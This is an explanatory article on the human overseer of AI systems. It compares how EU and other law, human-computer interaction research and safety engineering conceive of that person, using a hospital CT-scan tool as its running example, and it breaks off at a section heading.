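# The human role in human oversight of AI: legal, human-computer interaction and safety engineering conceptions

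## What human oversight means and who takes part in it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of assigning people to monitor an AI system while it is in use and to intervene when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and air traffic services all use some form of it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which are those in the categories subject to the Act's strictest design and use duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies those duties from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for others.

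Lawyers, designers of computer systems and safety engineers have each written about the person who oversees an AI system, mostly for their own purposes, and it is not clear that they mean the same person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition meant to serve all three fields. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to pick the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Someone who happens to notice a fault has done something useful but has not held the role of overseer.

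### The head CT scan

The same paper gives a hospital example that is hard to classify. A patient arrives with a head injury or a suspected stroke, and the doctors order a CT scan to find out quickly whether there is bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool analyses the images and can flag a suspected haemorrhage, attach a probability score, highlight the suspicious region and mark the case for earlier reading. It may also draft wording for the report. A radiologist then reads the scan, decides whether there is a bleed, and signs the report. The radiologist can accept the tool's output or override it by replacing, reversing or disregarding it.

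Two more people work farther from the patient. A senior radiologist audits the decisions for diagnostic errors. A clinical safety officer watches the tool for drift, a decline in performance that can occur when, for example, the hospital changes its scanners or starts treating a different mix of patients.

The tool may mistake a harmless calcification for blood, and repeated false alarms make staff pay less attention to later ones. It may also miss a real bleed, in which case the scan waits in the ordinary queue, and the radiologist who eventually opens it may already feel partly reassured because the tool didn't flag it.

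All three people help oversee the tool, guarding against the same kind of error with different evidence and on very different timescales. If the tool misses a small bleed, the reading radiologist is probably the only one who can still help that patient. The senior radiologist might find the error in an audit some weeks later and correct how the department works. The safety officer may never look at the scan, but could notice that misses have become more frequent since a software update and press the hospital to restrict or suspend the tool.

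Gaube and colleagues describe the radiologist's role in two ways. In the short version of their example, the radiologist is a user of the tool, and the senior radiologist and the safety officer are the oversight personnel. In the longer version, the reading radiologist is also an overseer, with authority to override the tool in individual cases, while senior colleagues and safety staff look for patterns across many cases. These are among the "layers" of oversight in their framework. They reconcile the two versions by treating "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold together.

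That seems right by definition. A user works with an AI system to get a task done. An overseer is someone an organisation assigns to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks. The radiologist is already a user, and she also becomes an overseer if the hospital gives her that job. The two roles then conflict, because she has to get through the worklist with the tool's help and check the tool at the same time. The senior radiologist doesn't have this conflict, but she has no chance to act before the report goes out.

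Other settings divide the roles differently. In automated insulin delivery, software adjusts a diabetic patient's dose from continuous glucose readings. Gaube and colleagues make the patient the main overseer in real time, since the patient can feel the symptoms of low blood sugar and can switch the automation off. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In it, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the AI Act, by contrast, does not require people who use a system privately to oversee it. She adds that an overseer under the Act can be an employee who uses the system at work or somebody from outside the organisation. The Act therefore allows both readings of the CT case.

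### The organisations behind them

The example also involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer, as *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines those terms. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company that sells the CT tool is the provider. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal and non-professional purposes. The hospital is the deployer. The radiologist works for the hospital and is not ordinarily a deployer herself.

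*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor in Article 3 of the Act, and the overseer is not one of them. Article 3 defines importers, distributors and authorised representatives, among other terms, but not the overseer or the user. The Act deals with the overseer later, chiefly in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use.

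"Operator" is especially easy to misread. To a safety engineer, an operator is the person who runs or supervises a machine or process, such as a pilot, a control-room technician or, in the hospital, the radiologist. In the AI Act, it means any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A safety engineer and a lawyer could therefore agree that "the operator is responsible" for a missed bleed when the engineer means the radiologist and the lawyer means the hospital or the vendor.

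Whether the CT tool counts as high-risk depends partly on medical device law. The Act treats certain AI systems in products as high-risk if the product falls under a listed EU safety law and that law requires an independent body to assess it. The medical device regulation is on the list, so the tool would very likely qualify, with duties from 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the list, which, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains, would have freed them from the Act's high-risk requirements. The Parliament and the Council rejected the move in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The rules may still change. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's public health committee wants to remove requirements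 that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and wants hospitals to have rules on the human oversight of high-risk devices.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases describe where a person stands in relation to a system's output. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has contributed something, typically an approval. With a human on the loop, the system runs by default and a person watches, able to stop it or change what it does. (In machine learning "human in the loop" can also refer to people who help to train a model, for example by labelling data, which is a separate matter.)

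The CT tool can involve both arrangements at once. The diagnosis has a human in the loop, because a bleed flagged by the tool becomes a diagnosis only when a radiologist signs a report. The order of the worklist may have a human on the loop. If the hospital lets the tool move suspicious scans to the top by itself, the new order stands unless somebody changes it. A bleed the tool misses may then be read late, which can harm the patient even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Saying that a system has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without saying which outputs the human has to approve.

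Neither phrase describes how well the person does the job. A radiologist's signature satisfies the first arrangement whether the radiologist studied the images for five minutes or glanced at the flag.

### Three terms for what can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when that output is wrong. For example, if an AI tool has not flagged a scan, a radiologist may dismiss a faint bright patch that would otherwise have worried her.

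Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Overseers need it and can lose it. For example, a safety officer who sees that alerts have fallen by a third, but does not know that the hospital replaced a scanner last month, knows what is happening but not what it means.

Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without judging them. It can look like automation bias, since both may end with a radiologist signing a wrong report. But a radiologist with automation bias has formed a judgement, which the tool has skewed, while one who rubber-stamps hasn't formed a judgement at all. She may have no time, or may have learned that disagreement brings only extra paperwork. The difference affects the remedy, because training people to distrust the tool will do little for someone with forty scans waiting.

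### Where the three traditions come from

Safety engineering's idea of the overseer comes from supervisory control, the study of people who direct machines that largely run themselves. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and William Verplank gave an influential account of it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). When signals between a person and a distant robot are delayed, steering by hand becomes slow and unstable. It works better to let a computer on the robot measure and correct each movement while the person sets goals, watches the robot's reports and occasionally gives new instructions. Engineers took a similar approach to aircraft, nuclear plants and factories, treating the human as one component in a larger system whose failures they had to anticipate. But in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that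 automation tends to leave people with the tasks designers could not automate, while taking away the daily practice that would keep them good at those tasks.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) took shape at about the same time, as people who were not programmers began to use computers. Its researchers drew on psychology and design, and they began by studying what a person doing a task at a screen notices, what she understands of how the machine works, and how a different layout might help her. When software started to recommend decisions, the field turned to how people use advice from a machine. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Ujwal Gadiraju describes the aim of HCI as designing interfaces and workflows that let people and AI collaborate effectively while humans keep meaningful control. HCI research therefore typically studies users, who may or may not also have an oversight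 role.

One of the legal tradition's two roots is the law on automated decisions. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The concern is partly with dignity, since people may object to having a machine decide their case even if the machine is accurate.

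The other root is product safety law, and large parts of the AI Act resemble a statute on lifts or toys. Article 3 defines the recall of a system, the bodies that assess conformity, and the CE marking by which a provider indicates that a product meets the rules. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. On this view, a human overseer is one protective measure among several, justified by making harm less likely or less severe. The two roots can lead to different conclusions. If radiologists made a very accurate tool slightly worse by intervening, product safety reasoning would count against involving them, but a patient who wants a doctor to decide might still object to leaving them out.

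### Four points of disagreement

The fields agree on the principle of oversight but, as their backgrounds would suggest, disagree on four questions about the person who carries it out.

The most basic question is whether law, human-computer interaction (HCI) and safety engineering define the overseer as the same person. The competent overseer in the statute, the busy user in the HCI laboratory and the operator in the control room may be different people who share a label. The second question is whether overseers can detect the errors they are there to catch, including errors in a tool that is usually right. The third is whether even able overseers have the time, information and authority at work that the law assumes. A radiologist may have plenty of authority but very little time, while a safety officer could easily have the reverse. The fourth is what a hospital would have to show before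 anyone could conclude that its oversight makes patients safer. It can show an inspector a name on a rota, a training certificate and an "override" button, but the fields disagree about what else is needed.

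## The law's view: a competent person with the power to intervene

The EU AI Act describes the overseer in two articles. Article 14 sets out what a person must be able to do with a high-risk system, and is mainly a design rule that the provider must meet. Article 26 sets out what sort of person the deployer must assign. Neither article places a duty on the overseer. If a radiologist stops paying attention to the CT tool, her employer or professional regulator may take it up with her, but these two articles give nobody a claim against her.

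### What oversight is for

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act that month. The Omnibus left this article alone. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. That is a requirement about what is possible. A vendor could meet it with a CT tool that any competent radiologist could oversee, and a hospital could still buy the tool and assign nobody. (The hospital would then be in breach of Article 26.)

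Under the second paragraph, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other design requirements. Those requirements cover matters such as training data, documentation and accuracy.

Oversight also has to cover misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and misuse is any use outside it. If the vendor has tested its CT tool only on adults and states this in the manual, a hospital that runs children's scans through it has gone beyond the intended purpose. The vendor could probably have foreseen this, so the oversight measures should allow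 for it.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that the Act never gives protecting human autonomy as the purpose of human oversight, although scholars and earlier EU policy documents often justify oversight that way. The three legal scholars still find room in the Act for wider aims, because fundamental rights include the right not to suffer discrimination. But the wording of Article 14 reflects concerns about product safety more than the older worry about machines making decisions that shape people's lives.

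### Who builds it

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The third paragraph allows two types, and a provider can use either or both. The provider builds the first type into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and identifies the second for the deployer to carry out. For the CT tool, the first type might include a display of the region that triggered a flag and a control that switches off the automatic reordering of the worklist. The second might include a rule that a senior radiologist rereads a sample of unflagged scans each week.

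Recitals, the explanatory statements at the front of an EU law, are not binding by themselves but help courts interpret the articles. *Recital 73*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds detail on the built-in measures. Where appropriate, a system should have operating limits that it cannot override itself, and it should respond to "the human operator". (Here "operator" must mean the person at the controls, despite the Act's own definition.) The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene, which a stop button alone would not do.

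The provider identifies both types of measure, including those it will never carry out itself. It knows the tool well but knows very little about the hospital. It can recommend that a second radiologist review doubtful cases without knowing whether the hospital has one on duty at night. Corrêa and colleagues cite this division of duties as one reason the Act only partly delivers the fairness that people hope for from oversight. They also object that the Act has no provisions on oversight of the organisation itself or on how long oversight should last.

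### The five abilities

The fourth paragraph comes closest to describing the overseer's job. It requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) combines two abilities. The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and the second is to monitor its operation to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The reading radiologist needs to know which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss, but the clinical safety officer is much better placed to notice that its performance has changed. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural and does not require any one of them to have all the abilities it lists, so a hospital could presumably divide them among its staff.

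Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, especially where a system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. This is unusual in a statute because it concerns the overseer's own mind and borrows a term from psychology. The provision covers only awareness. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still follow the tool's recommendation, and the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether mandating awareness is enough.

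Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. A score of 0.8 beside a CT scan could mean that eight in ten scans with that score contain a bleed, or it could be an internal number with no such meaning. A radiologist who confuses the two will put too much or too little weight on the flag, however carefully she looks at it.

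Point (d) covers the power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The wording is broad and does not require the person to give reasons. It also has consequences for design. If a recruitment system deleted low-ranked applications before anybody saw them, the recruiter would have a formal power to override its rankings but no way to use it on the deleted applications.

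Point (e) is the power to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. A safe state is easy to describe for the CT tool, where the worklist returns to its ordinary order. It is harder for automated insulin delivery, because a pump that simply stops leaves a diabetic patient without insulin. Someone therefore has to design what happens after the button is pressed.

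The first three points mainly concern what overseers know, and the last two concern what they can do. Article 14 sets no numerical requirement for any of them, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time per case. It also does not specify how a provider would show that a person can use these abilities under ordinary working conditions. Technical standards may eventually supply some of these details.

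### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with faces in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person rule is a different kind of requirement from the rest of Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a human in the loop a "gate" and a human on the loop a "switch". It reads the oversight that Article 14 generally demands as a switch, provided that the person is actually prepared and able to intervene. The two-person rule creates a gate, because the deployer may not act on a match without the confirmations.

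The rule has several weaknesses. Recital 73 allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatic logs could be enough to document the separate checks. A log can show that two people pressed "confirm", but not that the second looked at the photographs before agreeing with the first. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, a false match could lead to someone losing their liberty, yet the rule does not apply there if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

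Police forces face a further limit when they use a system to identify people after the event, for instance from recorded footage. Article 26 bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone "based solely" on the system's output. In a targeted search for a suspect, they generally also need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it when they use the system to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence.

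### The person the deployer has to find

The deployer's main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define any of these four terms.

Competence and training differ, since a radiologist may be excellent at reading scans but never have been taught how this particular tool fails. Authority must at least include the powers in Article 14(4). A junior doctor who has to telephone a consultant before departing from the tool's advice would have trouble exercising the power in point (d). Support is the vaguest of the four and possibly the most important. It could cover technical help, a colleague to consult, protection from a manager who dislikes delays, or enough time to do the job, which Article 26 does not mention separately.

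The same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated. A hospital can therefore set up a dedicated oversight team or add oversight to its radiologists' job descriptions. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. The power to suspend belongs to the organisation, so a safety officer who notices a decline in performance needs a way to reach whoever can exercise it.

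A separate duty on AI literacy applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. In 2025, Corrêa and colleagues cited it as one of the Act's answers to the worry that overseers know too little to challenge a system. The European Union has since weakened it in the Omnibus, which replaced the duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy with a duty to take measures that support its development, and added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still requires "necessary" competence for the overseers of high-risk systems, so the softer wording should not excuse a hospital that assigns someone who doesn't understand the tool.

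### When the duties apply

These duties are not yet in force. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the rules.

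Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its CT tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the tool without meeting Article 14 for as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private hospitals with an old, unchanged tool have no such deadline. Vendors tend to update their software, which may bring many systems under the rules sooner, although not every update changes the design significantly.

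The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product safety laws that protect people at least as well may take precedence over requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A device maker might therefore follow medical device law on how to design for oversight, while the hospital would still have to assign a competent person under the AI Act.

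The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main product regime and instructed the Commission to write equivalents of the Act's design requirements, presumably including Article 14, into EU machinery law. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. A factory may therefore get a robot that a person can oversee without having a duty under the AI Act to choose a competent person for the task, though workplace safety law could impose a similar duty.

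The Commission still has to issue guidelines on the oversight requirements. Its draft guidelines on classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Until a court interprets terms such as "effectively" and "necessary support", their meaning in practice will depend largely on the advice cautious lawyers give their clients.

### The reviewer of an automated decision

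Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view, and to contest the decision.

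A great deal therefore depends on the word "solely". If a bank employee plays a real part in refusing a loan, the refusal falls outside Article 22 and the applicant loses its protections. The decision's legal category depends on what the employee does as a reviewer.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, because it can't change the system's intended purpose or area of use. A bank that puts a conscientious loan officer between its credit-scoring system and its customers may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it remains subject to Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The bank therefore has a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role under the GDPR that it doesn't have for the overseer's role under the AI Act.

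Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as a demand for a human in the loop. That human could be a clerk who approves every refusal without reading it, and data protection authorities have long asked for more than that. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's national authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

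### SCHUFA and Uber

Two judgments from 2023 show how much can depend on this. The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for details of how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general account. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

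The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have no duty to her under Article 22.

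The judgment suggests that having a person at the end of the process is not enough. A loan officer may well have handled the application between the score and the refusal, but if she nearly always followed the score, the important decision was made before the file reached her. Baum and Laux draw a related distinction between people who form a judgement alongside a system and people who form it through the system. A loan officer who knows nothing about an applicant except the score is close to the second kind, so her agreement adds little as an independent check.

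The other judgment came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software picked up signs of fraud. Uber argued that these were human decisions, because specialist staff investigated the signals and two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act, and had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

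By Uber's account, its procedure required two people to agree, much like the AI Act's rule for biometric matches. The court was not satisfied without evidence of what those people contributed, and it left Uber to prove that the human review was real. Article 22 doesn't list what counts as proof, and a Dutch appeal court can't settle the question for the rest of the EU. But a company that relies on human reviewers would be unwise to offer only an organisation chart as evidence of their role.

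The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed GDPR amendments that would, among other things, make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The amendments were part of the same package as the AI Omnibus but moved more slowly, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation.

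### Definitions in the United Kingdom and California

The GDPR never defines human involvement, which is why so much has fallen to courts and regulators. Two newer laws attempt a definition.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. It became law in June 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not otherwise explain "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations declaring particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

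California defines human involvement more specifically. The state's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

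Suppose a lender's employee approves two hundred credit refusals a day and has never reversed one. In California, her technical knowledge and formal authority would not be enough for her to count as involved. She must also have analysed the output and the other relevant information, which she can hardly have done at that speed. The British test would probably lead to the same result, though what "meaningful" requires is more open to argument. A harder case is an employee who reads every file conscientiously but relies so heavily on the score that she almost always follows it. The Californian definition seems to treat her as involved, but under SCHUFA the score itself could still be an automated decision. An earlier Californian draft was closer to the European position because it included technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the agency dropped that part before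 finalising the rules.

The consequences differ as well. In the EU, if a decision was solely automated, the organisation needs one of the three permitted grounds. British law is more permissive. It tightly restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, but otherwise generally allows them if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In California, the definition determines whether people get advance notice, access to information about how the technology was used and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out.

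The Californian reviewer and the AI Act's overseer must both be able to interpret an output and have the authority to depart from it. However, the Californian test concerns what the reviewer did in the decision at issue, while the AI Act concerns what the overseer is equipped to do. An overseer may therefore properly watch a thousand outputs without intervening in any of them, but a reviewer who did the same would not meet the Californian test.

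### The case for requiring a person

Corrêa and colleagues collect three arguments from the literature for requiring a human, even though people are slow and make mistakes of their own. A person can correct errors and bias, answer for the outcome, and respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. Another argument, based on respect, does not depend on the person making better decisions.

Their example of individual circumstances is a student who keeps failing assignments. A system that applies fixed standards would record the failures. A teacher might talk to the student, discover an undiagnosed learning disability or younger siblings who need looking after, and arrange extra time or support. The example is persuasive because the teacher learns something that was never in the data. A loan officer who sees the same score and the same form as the software has no such advantage, even if she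 is kind. The argument therefore gives more support to a reviewer who can gather information and listen to the person concerned than to an overseer who only watches a screen. Article 14 does not require the overseer to hear from the people a system affects.

The argument about accountability starts from the fact that an AI system cannot be sued or punished. Corrêa and colleagues argue that liability serves to compensate victims and deter careless conduct, and that so far only humans can fulfil these purposes. This seems incomplete as an argument for an individual overseer, because hospitals and vendors are also legal persons, have far more money than a radiologist, and are deterred by fines too. A radiologist can add an explanation, since a patient or a court can ask her why she accepted the tool's output, and she can give reasons and admit to a mistake. Her explanation is worth having only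 if she had the knowledge and authority to decide otherwise. Critics suspect that the overseer's role often exists to supply somebody to blame.

Respect is harder to measure, but it may be the most fundamental reason for the law on automated decisions. Someone who has lost a job or been refused asylum can reasonably want a person to consider what she has to say before the decision becomes final. Article 22 supports this by giving her the right to express her point of view. A sham reviewer doesn't consider what she says, and arguably makes matters worse by letting her believe that someone did.

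The argument about leftover risk fits Article 14 best. No provider can test a system in every hospital, on every scanner and with every mix of patients. Someone on site may notice a problem that the provider could not have described in the manual, such as a new scanner producing streaks across the image that the tool has begun to misclassify as blood.

There is some evidence that human checks can remove many machine errors. EU law requires national authorities to screen air passengers' records automatically for possible links to terrorism and serious crime, and to have a person review each match before passing it on for action. In a 2022 judgment on that law, the Court of Justice noted that human review had rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019. The figure doesn't cover dangerous passengers whom the systems failed to flag, since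 nobody reviewed them, and it comes from a task in which the machine was usually wrong.

When a tool is usually right, an overseer has few errors to correct and many correct results she could wrongly override. Suppose the CT tool gets 4 scans in 100 wrong and the radiologist corrects 2 of them. If she also wrongly overrides 3 of the 96 correct results, there are 5 errors in total, one more than if she had not intervened. The errors are not equally serious, though, and a hospital might accept several false alarms to avoid one missed bleed.

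## The view from human-computer interaction: a user with limited attention and knowledge

A competent radiologist with full authority over the CT tool can still do harm by overriding its correct results, and the AI Act's list of abilities doesn't explain why she would. To find the reason, HCI researchers look at what she could see and understand when she decided, and whether her screen and her job allowed her to act on it.

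Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) argue in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* that people can oversee a system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and can predict how it processes information. An inspector who accepted this would have to examine the person as well as the software. Calero Valdez and colleagues also note that the Act uses the term "transparency", while researchers have more often used "explainability". Transparency sounds like a physical property that an engineer could measure on the tool alone, whereas explainability depends on whether a particular person understands. A vendor could publish the tool's miss rate for every size and location of bleed, but this wouldn't help a radiologist who has never opened the manual containing the figures.

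Showing users more information on screen might not help them oversee a system. Calero Valdez and colleagues point out that people can process only part of what a system shows them, and that a large volume of information may lead them to trust an output without checking it. Designers who assume a perfectly rational user may therefore strengthen the biases that oversight should guard against.

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and she notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and an action must be feasible at the time. Suppose a patient moved during the scan, and the tool missed a bleed in the blurred images. The radiographer may have recorded the movement in a different computer system. The tool may have shown a warning about image quality, but in small grey type among a dozen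 other notices. The radiologist may have read the warning but thought it concerned only the images, not the tool's result. Or she may have understood it but had no free scanner to repeat the scan.

Each of these would appear in the hospital's statistics simply as a missed bleed, and replacing the radiologist would fix none of them. HCI researchers therefore treat good oversight as a property of the person, the system and the workplace together.

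### Four conditions for effective oversight

The best-known attempt to define effective oversight along these lines is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

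Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The radiologist reading the scan has this power over the diagnosis because she writes the report. She may not have it over the worklist if the hospital's software makes her open scans in the order the tool chose. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button. A "report a problem" link beside the CT result would be a pseudo-option if it led to an inbox nobody reads.

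A person has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it, even if their knowledge is imperfect. The radiologist can see the images and the patient's history, but she probably doesn't know that the tool has missed more bleeds since its last update. The clinical safety officer may know this but be unable to read a scan. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This omission matters because a radiologist who can see that the tool analysed the wrong set of images knows to ignore the result.

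Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. An overseer can lose it through exhaustion or because the job is monotonous. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles and whose work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. With the CT tool, the safety officer is the most likely to have this problem, if her dashboard has looked the same every morning for a year.

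An overseer with fitting intentions genuinely aims to reduce risks and gives suitable weight to other people's interests. Even a well-meaning radiologist has a reason not to look for problems in an unflagged scan if her department rewards fast reporting, and being both user and overseer makes this worse. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in recruitment, where a manager who has to invite the best candidates must also correct unfair rankings. If the only available correction is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't fully serve both aims.

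Most of the conditions fit the AI Act fairly well. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and stop a system with causal power and self-control, and the duties to enable understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. They find little in the Act that matches fitting intentions, since the law deals more with what people do than with what they want. They also leave competence out of the definition, though Article 26 lists it first. In their view, competence makes the conditions easier to meet, but a very competent person who is half asleep, or whose decisions nobody carries out, is not an effective overseer.

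The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. One consequence is that a hospital which denies its radiologist the information she needs can't fairly hold her responsible for the missed bleed. (They caution against reading this as a definition of legal responsibility.)

The account's weakness is its reliance on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions system require different kinds of power and knowledge. This makes the definition hard to test, since whenever an overseer misses an error, someone can say afterwards that her epistemic access must have been insufficient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal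 data, instead defines effective oversight by its results, as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A hospital could use both definitions, counting errors to find out whether its oversight works and, if it doesn't, checking the four conditions to find out why.

### Appropriate reliance

Counting an overseer's errors requires a standard for good oversight. In HCI, that standard is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls much the same ability "warranted trust" and treats it, along with situation awareness, as central to oversight.

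Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's correct outputs and overriding its wrong ones, which is different from relying on it a moderate amount. Two radiologists might each review 1,000 outputs from an AI tool, 50 of them wrong, and each override 50. One overrides exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The other overrides at random, which on average corrects 2.5 wrong outputs and introduces errors into 47.5 correct ones, leaving 95 errors in total. Both have an override rate of 5%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would think them equally good.

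How much reliance has to improve depends on what the hospital hopes to gain. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to notice that something is wrong. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Synergy requires the overseer to leave the system alone when it is right, which is surprisingly hard when the system is good.

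### Oversight as signal detection

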